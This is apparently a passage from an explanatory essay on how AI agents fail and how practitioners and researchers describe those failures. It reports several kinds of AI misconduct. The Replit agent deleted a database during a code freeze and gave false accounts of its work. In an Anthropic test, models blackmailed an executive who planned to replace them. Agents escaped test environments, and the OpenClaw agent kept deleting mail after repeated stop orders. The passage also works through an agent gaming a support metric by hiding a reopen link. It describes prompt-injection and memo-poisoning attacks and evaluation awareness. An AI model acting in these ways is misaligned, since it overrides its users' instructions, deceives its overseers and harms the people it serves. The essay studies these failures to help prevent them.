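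The way developers score models can still cause the error. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by leaving a blank. If the test deducts a point for a wrong answer, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model should leave a blank. OpenAI researchers made this argument in 2025. If they are right, some hallucinations are close to specification gaming, because the scoring rewards models for guessing when they should admit that they don't know.

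"Drift" implies a gradual change, but practitioners use it for changes in different things. Kjetil J.D. uses it for changes in an agent's behaviour over a long session. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) reports that a panel of engineers discussed "semantic and embedding drift". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that software can find similar texts. If a company's documents change but their stored embeddings do not, searches get worse even though the model is the same. Andrew Hatch of Cisco, in the QCon San Francisco talk *Adapt or Drift* (2026), applies the term to whole organisations that move towards failure while appearing to operate normally.

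These problems need different fixes, such as restarting the session or updating the embeddings. Session drift is a poor explanation for the Replit agent's second violation because it came at the start of the day's work.

### Too much permission

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used rankings of software security risks, has included "excessive agency" in its list for language models since the first edition in 2023. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Whether the model hallucinated or an attacker tricked it, OWASP looks for the root cause in the functions, permissions or autonomy that developers gave the system.

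OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's email through an add-on that can also send messages. An attacker sends the person an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. An add-on that can only read mail would prevent this, as would read-only access to the account or making the user press "send" on every message.

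Practitioners inherited the principle of least privilege from computer security. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975, saying that a program should get only the access it needs. They also described complete mediation, a term OWASP uses for the rule that a system must check every request. OWASP has since extended least privilege to "least agency" for agents, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as the minimum autonomy a task requires.

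Alignment researchers had a similar worry in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues suggested that designers might penalise an agent for getting into positions where it could easily do damage. A cleaning robot, for example, might be penalised for carrying a bucket of water into a room full of delicate electronics. The researchers wanted to change the robot's objective so that it would avoid the room, whereas OWASP would block its access to the room.

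Practitioners now take excessive agency more seriously. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list.

### Rogue agents

OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025, with "rogue agents" as its tenth entry. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives the "Replit meltdown" as its example of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

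A month later, Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, called rogue agents "autonomous insider threats". In security, an insider threat is usually an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. But the same slides describe the Replit agent as having "hallucinated" a maintenance task, which makes the deletion sound like an error. They then quote Replit's chief executive, Masad, as saying that the agent hid what it had done and lied about it. In The Register and Fortune, the accusations of lying come from Lemkin, the angry customer, not from Masad. The misattribution makes the charge of deceit look better supported than it is.

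Security companies interpret the "rogue agent" category differently. Zealynx says that "rogue does not mean malicious" and includes reward hacking, such as a support agent that closes tickets after giving partial answers because it is scored on the number of tickets resolved. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* lists "goal drift and scheming", in which agents appear compliant while pursuing hidden objectives. Practitioners' use of "rogue agent" therefore covers agents with hidden aims, but also agents that outsiders have hijacked and agents with badly chosen metrics.

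Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from a security vendor, shows why permissions are not always enough. A fictional agent called Indexer maintains a company's search index. It reads a planted document, written like an internal memo, which claims that engagement is the best sign of a document's value. Indexer stays within its permissions but starts to rank rarely opened pages lower, including security warnings, and a compliance review misses a known vulnerability. Snyk recommends a machine-readable statement of an agent's expected inputs, tools and outputs, and regular checks that important documents still appear in searches.

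Two of the three kinds of drift in Snyk's lesson have close research equivalents. "Proxy optimization" means pursuing a measurable substitute for the real goal, which researchers would usually call reward hacking. "Constraint-satisfying misbehavior" is specification gaming. The third, "objective reinterpretation", is a change in the agent's understanding of its task. Indexer's understanding changed because of text it read, which is closer to Breunig's context poisoning than to a flaw in training.

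Researchers also use "rogue", sometimes to describe how an AI system is deployed rather than an agent's character. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Researchers introduced that term for AI systems running outside their developer's safety measures, so it concerns where the system runs and who controls it.

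### One incident, four repairs

Each description of the Replit case suggests a different repair:

| Description | Cause it implies | Repair | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent produced false statements | Check its statements against the database and documentation | It deletes the database again |
| Drift | The freeze lost its effect as the session went on | Repeat the rule or restart the session | It breaks the rule in a fresh session |
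| Excessive agency | An agent in development could change live data | Separate the databases and require approval for deletions | It writes fake reports |
| Rogue agent | The agent acted against its instructions and hid it | Suspend it, revoke its access and preserve the records | A replacement with the same access makes the same mistake |

Replit mainly treated the case as excessive agency. This was probably the right priority, because separating the databases prevents such a deletion whether the agent is confused or deceptive. But better permissions could not make the agent's reports honest, and Lemkin needed accurate reports to decide what to do next.

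### Why "I panicked" proves little

After the event, when Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", which suggests that an emotion made it act rashly. By then its context contained the commands it had run and their results, but no record of the computation that had led to each command, so it had to work backwards from the transcript, much like an outside reader. It had also learned from human writing, in which people who confess to a disaster often say that they panicked. Breunig's warning about apologies to angry users applies here too.

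Models can describe their own workings wrongly even without an angry user. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

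An agent's account can still suggest what to check. The Replit agent was right that it had broken its instructions, but wrong about the rollback. Its reference to "months of work" is hard to reconcile with a project that was only days old. Logs could show whether a query had returned nothing just before the deletion, but not whether the agent had panicked. If a query had returned nothing, engineers could make such failures produce a clear error message.

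Lemkin reached a similar conclusion. He told Fortune that all AI systems "lie", and that if he had known this at the time, he would have challenged what the agent told him about the database.

### Wrong aims and deception

Alignment researchers have terms for failures in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that works well in training but differs from the intended one in new conditions. The robot that scrubbed clean desks in a filthy factory is an example of both goal misgeneralisation and a failure of inner alignment. Its behaviour wasn't deceptive, so its designers would have found the problem if they had tested it in such a factory.

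Researchers generally use "deception" when a system induces a false belief because this helps it achieve something, so a false statement alone is not enough. The Replit agent's claim about the rollback could have been deception or a bad guess. To find out, someone could replay the conversation many times, varying who asks and what the agent stands to lose. An error is more likely if the agent gives everyone the same wrong answer, and deception is more likely if it is wrong only when the truth would expose it.

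In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a more worrying possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. A model with the wrong aim might behave well in training because it understands that its developers would otherwise change it, then behave differently once in use.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) brings this concern into security as the "agentic insider threat", an agent that acquired a subtly wrong goal in training and passes every test before deployment. The survey argues that lists organised by type of attack will misclassify this threat because it involves no outside attacker. It also states that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true only because the definition requires the agent to pass, and it doesn't show that such agents exist. The category includes both models that recognise tests and models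 whose testers never tried the right conditions. More varied tests would help with the second kind but might not help with the first.

### The agentic misalignment study

In June 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would act like malicious insiders. *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read and send email. The study borrowed the term "insider threat" from security six months before OWASP published its list for agents.

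In the best-known scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a control version, where nobody threatened to replace the models and the company's plans did not conflict with their goals, none of them misbehaved. Instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

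Anthropic described the models' behaviour as "deliberate strategic reasoning", because many wrote out the ethical problem and went ahead anyway. This makes confusion a less likely explanation than in the Replit case. The models wrote this reasoning before they acted, so it is better evidence than an apology afterwards. It may still leave out what influenced them.

The setting was highly artificial. Lynch and colleagues had closed off milder options and put the compromising information where the model could hardly miss it. A model might have treated the scenario as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised a broader objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, and criticised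 the research on AI for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and attributing motives too readily. The blackmail study did have a control condition, but the other criticisms are harder to dismiss.

The objection that models may have suspected a test can also make the results more worrying. In another version, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that it was, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If a model takes a share *s* of its tests for real situations, the rate that testers observe is

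observed rate = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

where *p* is the rate when it believes the situation is real and *q* is the rate when it suspects a test. With these figures and *s* = 0.1, testers would observe about 11 per cent, although the rate in situations the model believed were real would be 55 per cent. The calculation is only illustrative. It relies on what the model wrote about its own beliefs, and the runs it judged to be real may have differed in other ways.

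People can take the study seriously without thinking that current models are hostile. In November 2025, Hubinger, who worked on the study, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub) that most current models were "pretty well aligned" despite some issues, and that he worried more about future models.

### When agents left their test environments

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Critics could not dismiss these events as fiction, but the events did not reveal the agents' motives. In September the US Senate held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", where METR's president testified about the attack on Hugging Face. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, used the plainer word "incidents"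 and stressed the need for factual information about what people had observed.

Plain words are practical in such cases. A developer who describes a failure of isolation can repair the isolation without settling what the agent wanted. "Rogue" invites people to imagine a motive before anyone has investigated. The choice of words may have little effect on the public, though. Hou and colleagues had people in the United States read about AI in either human-like or neutral language, and the wording barely changed their views. People who read explicit warnings, including passages from Anthropic's blackmail study, changed their views substantially. The experiment measured only the immediate effect of one reading session, so repeated exposure might matter more.

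The disadvantage of plain words became clear after an AISI evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the models could tell that they were being evaluated. A team that uses only "hallucination" and "excessive agency" has no way to state this disagreement, and will probably count fewer failures in testing as progress. Researchers would also ask whether the improvement disappears when the tests become harder to recognise.

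Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separates known misalignment from two kinds that its tests may have missed, one pervasive and the other appearing only in certain contexts. Anthropic judged that severe, pervasive misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely, and that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind was low. One of the limitations it listed is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

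Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

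The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as models become more capable, even if the models behave just as well in tests.

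## Intent engineering and the meanings of agent intent (2026)

METR and Anthropic disagreed about how well anyone can tell what a model's aims are. In 2026 practitioners also began to write about aims, but they usually meant the aim a company gives its agent. They called this aim the agent's intent, and they called writing it down intent engineering.

The AI commentator Nate B. Jones argued for the term in February 2026, in *Klarna saved $60 million and broke its company*. According to Jones, prompt engineering was about telling AI what to do, context engineering is about telling it what to know, and intent engineering is about telling it "what to want". Jones defines intent engineering as making an organisation's goals, values, trade-offs and decision boundaries "machine-readable and machine-actionable". Without intent engineering, an agent may succeed at the wrong thing because it pursues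 whatever the company can measure, which alignment researchers would call a failure of outer alignment.

### What happened at Klarna

Jones's main example is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In February 2024 it launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Klarna* gives the first month's results. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers resolved their requests in under 2 minutes instead of 11 and were as satisfied as with human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25 per cent. Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's claim that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff.

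In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the pursuit of lower costs had gone too far. He called cost "a too predominant evaluation factor" and said the result was "lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, called this a reversal. That September, he told Reuters that the company had "over indexed a little bit" and was correcting course (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

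Jones infers that the assistant optimised for speed because it could measure speed, while nobody had encoded brand trust or the long-term value of a customer. Siemiatkowski blamed the weight that managers gave to cost, not the assistant's objective. Klarna also measured more than speed, since it had reported satisfaction and repeat inquiries from the first month.

The hiring does not fit very well with the claim that the assistant failed. It began with two people, and Siemiatkowski wanted the new staff to eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna used through outside firms. According to March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, he complained that outsourced agents had historically known little about the product and followed rigid templates. Some of the poor quality may therefore have come from cheap human support. The assistant's workload kept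 growing, and on Klarna's third-quarter 2025 earnings call Siemiatkowski said it was equivalent to 853 full-time jobs and put the saving at $60 million.

Klarna's own figures need some caution too, because the company published many of them while preparing to sell shares. The assistant also gets the easier questions, so equal average satisfaction doesn't show that it would do as well as a person on the same question. Siemiatkowski said that customers with complex problems tend to be happier with a skilled person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told the trade publication CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that could not handle complicated requests.

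How much money the assistant saved is also unclear. Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the launch, and by $37 million in 2024, according to the newsletter Fintech Takes, which reviewed the company's share prospectus.

Later retellings mix these kinds of evidence, and one reverses a central figure: Vidmar writes in *Klarna Saved $60 Million with AI* that repeat contacts "jumped 25%", but the original figure was a 25% drop.

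| Claim | Who made it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution time fell from 11 minutes to under 2 | Klarna | Company measurement |
| Repeat inquiries fell by 25 per cent | Klarna | Company measurement |
| Satisfaction matched that of human agents | Klarna | Company measurement, with easier questions going to the assistant |
| Too much weight on cost lowered quality | Siemiatkowski | His judgement, without figures |
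| The assistant pursued speed because nobody encoded other goals | Jones | Inference from the results and the interview |
| Repeat contacts rose by 25 per cent | Vidmar | Contradicts Klarna's measurement |

Klarna's business survived, whatever happened to its service. In the second quarter of 2026, it reported annual revenue growth of 27 per cent and a profit of $9 million. The case is decent evidence that managers gave cost too much weight, but weak evidence that an AI agent pursued the wrong goal.

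### The eight parts of an intent

Product Compass, a newsletter for product managers, offers one of the more detailed versions of intent engineering. It defines intent as what "determines how an agent acts when instructions run out" and divides it into eight parts. Its worked example is a support agent for a company that sells software to other businesses.

| Part | In the support agent's specification | Closest research concept |
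|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Trust matters more than speed, and speed more than cost | None |
| Objective | Resolve simple problems without adding to the customer's frustration | Outer alignment |
| Desired outcomes | The customer confirms the fix and opens no new ticket on the topic within 24 hours | Outer alignment |
| Health metrics | Repeat contacts do not increase | Side constraints |
| Organisational context | Many users are non-technical administrators under time pressure | None |
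| Constraints | Software stops the agent from promising refunds | Control |
| Autonomy boundaries | A person approves goodwill credits | Oversight |
| Stop rules | Hand over legal questions, and halt if constraints conflict | Corrigibility |

The objective and the outcomes correspond closely to outer alignment. An agent could achieve every listed outcome and still disappoint the company, because a fix that fails after two days still meets the requirement of no new ticket within 24 hours.

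In Product Compass's framework, health metrics only prompt the agent to be more cautious. They resemble side constraints, which are limits an agent must respect however much it would gain by breaking them, but they are less strict. They are also weaker than the guardrail metrics they come from, which can block a release in product experiments. The framework's example leaves out numerical thresholds "to avoid the illusion that the agent is directly monitoring live metrics". An agent in the middle of one conversation can't see, for example, whether repeat contacts have risen this month.

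The autonomy boundaries sort decisions into four zones, in which the agent may act alone, act alone with logging and a way to undo the action, propose an action for approval, or only advise a person who then acts. This is a form of oversight, and Product Compass adds that the constraints should be tighter when users understand less of what the agent is doing. Research on scalable oversight addresses a further problem, which is that the person who approves a proposal may be unable to judge it.

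Stop rules are the loosest match, because corrigibility is about accepting correction from people, while most of Product Compass's stop rules rely on the agent to notice that it should stop. For example, the support agent hands over a case when its confidence falls below 0.6, so it carries on if it is confidently wrong.

Even a careful specification can contradict itself. In the example, software prevents the agent from modifying account settings, but the autonomy boundaries allow "account changes" once a person approves. The agent must also halt if its confidence drops below 0.5 twice in a row, but this rule should rarely apply because the agent should have handed over the case after the first drop.

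### An inheritance from management

Most of the framework comes from management. Product Compass credits Netflix's principle of leading with "context not control" and the literature on objectives and key results, a method of setting company goals. Scaled Agile's *AI-Native Intent, Specifications, and Context* (2026), part of a method for coordinating large software projects, opens with the business writer Stephen Bungay's advice to tell people what to achieve and why. Managers have long had to direct people whose work they cannot watch, so they had good reason to think about these questions before anyone deployed AI agents.

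Paul Duignan promotes DoView, a way of diagramming an organisation's goals and the steps towards them. In *Nate Jones's 'Intent Engineering' Is DoView Outcomes Modeling*, he argues that Jones is describing this method "without realising it", and that organisations have used it for more than two decades.

It is harder to show that Jones borrowed from alignment research. In a video that Duignan quotes, Jones calls for "alignment infrastructure" and ways to correct "alignment drift". But managers also use "alignment" for getting everyone in a company to work towards the same goals, so the word alone doesn't show where Jones got the idea.

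There is little evidence so far that intent documents improve an agent's work. Duignan and colleagues tested a DoView diagram on an airline customer service benchmark. The model succeeded on 76 per cent of tasks without the diagram and 78 per cent with it, a difference Duignan puts within the margin of error. He suggests that a more detailed diagram or a harder task might show a benefit. Ivanova cites an IBM survey in which only about one AI project in four delivered the promised return. Jones attributes similar figures to missing intent, but a project can also disappoint because the tool is poor or nobody uses it.

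### What /goal covers

In spring 2026 two labs built part of this idea into their coding agents. OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex on 30 April (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*), and Anthropic added one to Claude Code on 12 May. The programmer types a condition, such as "all tests pass", and the agent keeps working without further prompts until the condition holds.

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that each time Claude finishes a turn, a small, fast model checks whether the goal's condition is met. If it is not yet met, Claude continues and uses the checker's reason as guidance. The goal ends if the checker judges the condition met or impossible. Codex loops until it evaluates the goal as complete or has spent its token budget. According to Willison, OpenAI implemented this mainly with two prompts that the software adds at the end of a turn.

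Without the command, Claude has to decide for itself what is "good enough" and may stop too early, according to an explanation from Anthropic that Osmani quotes in *Practical Loop Engineering*. A separate checker also prevents the agent from being the only judge of its own work. But the checker in Claude Code relies on the condition and what the conversation shows. If the agent weakens a failing test and runs it again, the conversation will show both the weakened test and that all tests pass, but the condition did not forbid weakening tests.

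Product Compass counts only two of its eight parts, the objective and the desired outcomes, as covered by /goal. That is probably too low a count of what a programmer can write in a goal. Product Compass's own example of a good goal, to release a login system "without breaking existing sessions", includes something that must not get worse. OpenAI also recommends that a goal state what Codex should not change and when it should stop. The count better describes what the command enforces, since /goal adds no limits on the agent's access, which still depends on permissions the programmer sets elsewhere.

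The early versions also handled questions to the user poorly. Product Compass gave Claude Code a goal that required three answers from the user, and the checker ran seven times without waiting for them. Codex users reported that it could ask about 150 duplicate questions. By July, *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) described a version of Codex that pauses and notifies the user when something blocks its progress.

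### Two minutes or six

Suppose a company uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent can send a standard answer, which takes 2 minutes, and 25 per cent of these customers come back because the answer did not help. Or it can find a real solution, which takes 6 minutes, and 5 per cent come back. If the company tells the agent to minimise the time per contact, the agent should send standard answers.

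Counting the repeat contacts doesn't change this. If customers who return get the same treatment and come back at the same rate *r*, a problem that takes *t* minutes per contact takes on average

*t* / (1 − *r*)

minutes in total. That is about 2.7 minutes with standard answers and 6.3 minutes with real solutions, so standard answers still save the company time.

Customers also lose time to repeat contacts. Each problem leads to *r* / (1 − *r*) of them on average, which is 0.33 for standard answers and 0.05 for real solutions. If each repeat takes *c* minutes of the customer's time in waiting and explaining, and the company values those minutes as highly as its own, real solutions are better whenever *c* is more than 13. The agent cannot learn from its ticket times how much a customer's minutes should count, so somebody at the company has to decide. Jones is right that many companies have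 never written such decisions down.

The company could instead add a health metric and require that no more than 10 per cent of customers come back. Giving everyone standard answers would break this limit, so an agent that has to treat all customers alike will choose real solutions. An agent that can choose case by case will use both. It can send standard answers to a quarter of the customers and solve the problems of the rest, which brings the share who come back to exactly 10 per cent and the average time down to 5 minutes. The company may not have meant to allow this.

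Then the agent finds an easier way to meet the limit. It writes the message that closes each case, so it can leave out the link for reopening the case. Suppose everyone with an unsolved problem comes back if the link is there, but only 40 per cent find another way to make contact if it isn't. Standard answers then produce a repeat-contact rate of 25% × 0.4 = 10 per cent.

| Policy | Minutes per contact | Customers who come back | Customers left with a problem |
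|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answers | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| Real solutions | 6 | 5% | 5% |
| Standard answers for a quarter, solutions for the rest | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Standard answers without the link | 2 | 10% | 25% |

The last policy meets the limit in the least time and leaves as many problems unsolved as the first. An agent can find it without any hostility towards customers, just by trying different closing messages and keeping the ones that produce the best figures. A fall in repeat contacts, like the one Klarna reported, is good news only if dissatisfied customers can still get through.

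The company can fix this gap by having ordinary software add the link to every message. It can also call a sample of customers who did not come back, which would reveal similar tricks. Defining the outcome as one the customer "confirms", as Product Compass does, also helps, because a customer who has given up will not confirm the fix.

### Three things called intent

Practitioners use "intent" in at least three senses. The oldest in chatbots is what the user means. *Getting to the Heart of the Ask* (Gauzza, 2025) describes an assistant that recognizes that a user who writes "bug" wants what the company's software calls an "issue". NeMo Guardrails similarly interprets each incoming message.

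Jones and Product Compass use "intent" to mean what the organisation wants. Scaled Agile defines intent as the "why" behind a product, including which customers to serve and which problems to solve. Anthropic teaches a workflow in which a product owner approves a file called intent.md, and Claude then writes the requirements and design from it.

Security companies are often concerned with what the agent itself is pursuing. PointGuard AI, for example, warns of rogue agents with hidden objectives.

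At the support desk, all three can differ:

| Meaning | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | A refund for a broken kettle | Ask the customer |
| What the organisation wants | To pay valid claims and keep its customers | Ask the managers and read the policy |
| What the agent is pursuing | The fewest minutes per ticket | Change the conditions and see what it does |

Christiano defines intent alignment as A trying to do what H wants, which connects the last row with one of the others. Intent engineering describes what H wants. This is useful when the agent is trying to help but lacks information, like the assistant in Christiano's example that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. A note about the preference would fix that mistake, but it wouldn't help if the assistant already knew about the preference and bought whatever was quickest to find.

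The definition also includes only one party, H. If a customer wants a refund that the company doesn't want to pay, someone has to decide whose wishes the agent should serve before anyone can judge whether it is aligned.

### Whose agent is it?

Lawyers have dealt with this question for centuries, because people have long hired others to act for them. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares alignment research with agency law, the rules for a person who acts on a principal's behalf.

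Both fields have to deal with incomplete instructions. Suppose you tell an agent to send a document overnight for up to $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. One courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. If the post has been unreliable lately, the agent may choose the courier, because the law gives agents implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. If the agent spends $150, it may have to pay the extra $50 itself. Riedl and Desai see alignment training as the technical counterpart of implied authority, because it helps a model fill in what the user left out.

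Agency law also imposes a duty of loyalty, which they think alignment research has neglected. In one of their examples, a user asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within the limit and may never learn that it was available for $25 less. Nothing obvious went wrong by the usual standards of helpfulness and harmlessness, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

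A model's own values can create the same conflict. In another version, the agent prefers a more expensive seller because that seller opposes animal cruelty, which fits the values its developer trained into it. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the platform's instructions above the developer's, and both above the user's. An agent that follows this order can be disloyal to a user who thinks it is working for them.

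The law also protects third parties, the people an agent deals with. They need to know that the agent acts for someone else, and who that principal is, so that they can decide whether to do business and whom to hold responsible. For example, some bots reserve restaurant tables and resell the bookings. If nobody turns up, the table sits empty and the restaurant doesn't know whom to charge. Riedl and Desai would therefore extend the honesty that developers train into models to include disclosing the principal.

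Their claim that computer science considers only an agent and its programmer or user is too strong. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) had already treated alignment as involving the assistant, its user, its developer and society. But the legal rules are more specific than most research on the subject, and they cover conflicts between principals and duties to outsiders, which have no separate place in the eight-part framework. Duties to outsiders matter in the case of the company's support agent. It works for the company, so the customer is a third party, and loyalty to the company would not by itself stop the agent from hiding the link.

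Courts cannot simply apply agency law to software. The law influences human agents partly through penalties, such as making them pay the extra $50, and Riedl and Desai acknowledge that penalties do not work on a program. Courts would have to penalize the companies that build or deploy it instead.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Practitioners have also noticed that much of an organisation's intent exists only in people's memories. *The Intent Debt* (Osmani, 2026) takes its title from the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's term for the goals, limits and reasons that a team never recorded. It is one of three kinds of debt, along with technical debt in the code and cognitive debt in what people no longer understand. Osmani argues that agents can reduce technical debt by tidying the code and cognitive debt by explaining it, but can only guess at a missing reason.

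A program may wait 300 milliseconds before it reacts to typing. The code looks the same whether someone chose that figure after careful tests with users or typed it once and never thought about it again. An agent that has to change the program may confidently invent a reason for the delay, or it may "fix" a bug by deleting a check that someone added after an incident years ago. The tests might still pass, because they recorded what the program did and not why.

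New employees pick up such reasons from colleagues over months. An agent starts most sessions without them, so missing records that once caused a team problems when someone joined or left now cause problems in every session and for every agent. Osmani recommends that teams write down the reason for a decision when they make it, especially where a mistake would have serious consequences, and keep the reasons in a file the agents read. He accepts that no specification can capture everything.

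This adds to the research picture of a designer who writes an objective for a new system. Most companies use agents on existing systems, whose purposes have built up over years and come from people who may have left. An agent could be perfectly honest and well-meaning and still not know why the check is there. Osmani may be too pessimistic about guessing, since an agent can also search old messages or ask a colleague, but it first needs to notice that a reason might be missing.

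### Telling an agent what to want

The biggest gap in intent engineering is that telling an agent what to want, as Jones puts it, does not make the agent want it. The company's document enters the model's context, and how the model uses it depends largely on training. Labs train their models to adopt the goals in their instructions, so for ordinary tasks the difference between what an agent is told to want and what it wants is often small. But when METR tested o3, the model cheated even though it could reliably tell that its plan was not what the user intended.

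Product Compass attributes most failures to incomplete intent and suggests testing for completeness by giving the specification to another person. If that person would make the same decisions under pressure, the agent "has a chance". This is a good way to find missing information, but it assumes that the reader wants to keep the job and treat customers decently, as people usually do. A dishonest employee could understand the specification equally well and still make different decisions.

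The framework partly allows for this, because it advises companies to enforce any important constraint in software as well as in the prompt. A constraint enforced in software works whatever the agent is pursuing. It can block a refund or add a link to a message, but it can't make the agent look for a real solution.

Product Compass also cites Anthropic's research *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, as support for putting reasons into an agent's specification. According to Product Compass, models that learned the reasons for good behaviour handled new situations far better than models that learned only from demonstrations. But the models learned those reasons in training, not from a specification in their context, so the finding is better evidence that labs can influence what a model pursues than that their customers can do so with a document.

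A company can at least test whether its document is working. It could give the support agent the same specification and goals in two sets of test conversations, but mention in one set that a technical fault has stopped the recording of ticket times and repeat contacts. An agent that pursues the company's goals should solve as many problems in both sets. If it solves fewer when told that these figures aren't being recorded, it has been trying to improve the figures rather than meet the goals, and stating the company's intent more clearly is unlikely to be enough.

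## Stop commands, approvals and kill switches (2025 to 2026)

An agent's specification often requires it to wait for a person's approval before doing anything drastic. If it acts anyway, the person can order it to stop. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried both with an agent sorting her email, and neither worked.

### The inbox incident

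Yue was running OpenClaw on her Mac mini. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that acts through its owner's accounts and takes orders by chat message. In posts from 23 February that Willison reproduces, she says she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

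Yue's screenshots show the agent running a command labelled "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", which excluded only the messages on its keep list. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

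Afterwards she told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. It replied that she was right to be upset. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent then saved her rule in MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. The apology is weak evidence, like the one from the Replit agent that broke a code freeze, but saving the rule was a real repair.

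The story spread quickly because of Yue's job. Fortune (2026) called her the most talked about person at Meta for a day, and 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* quotes her calling the incident a "rookie mistake".

The incident databases differ on the damage. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "attempted to delete" emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, says it deleted hundreds. "Attempted" is probably too weak, since Yue described the deletions as happening. However, the commands in her screenshots moved messages to the trash, where people can often recover them.

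The OECD summary also says that the agent "ignored her commands", which conflates two problems. The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting emails without approval, but not why it continued after three new messages telling it to stop.

### How a summary loses a rule

Compaction starts when a conversation nears the limit of the context window. If the window holds 128,000 tokens and the harness compacts at 80 per cent, this happens at a little over 100,000 tokens. An inbox clean-up might go like this:

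1. The user asks for suggestions and tells the agent to wait. The instruction takes up about 20 tokens.
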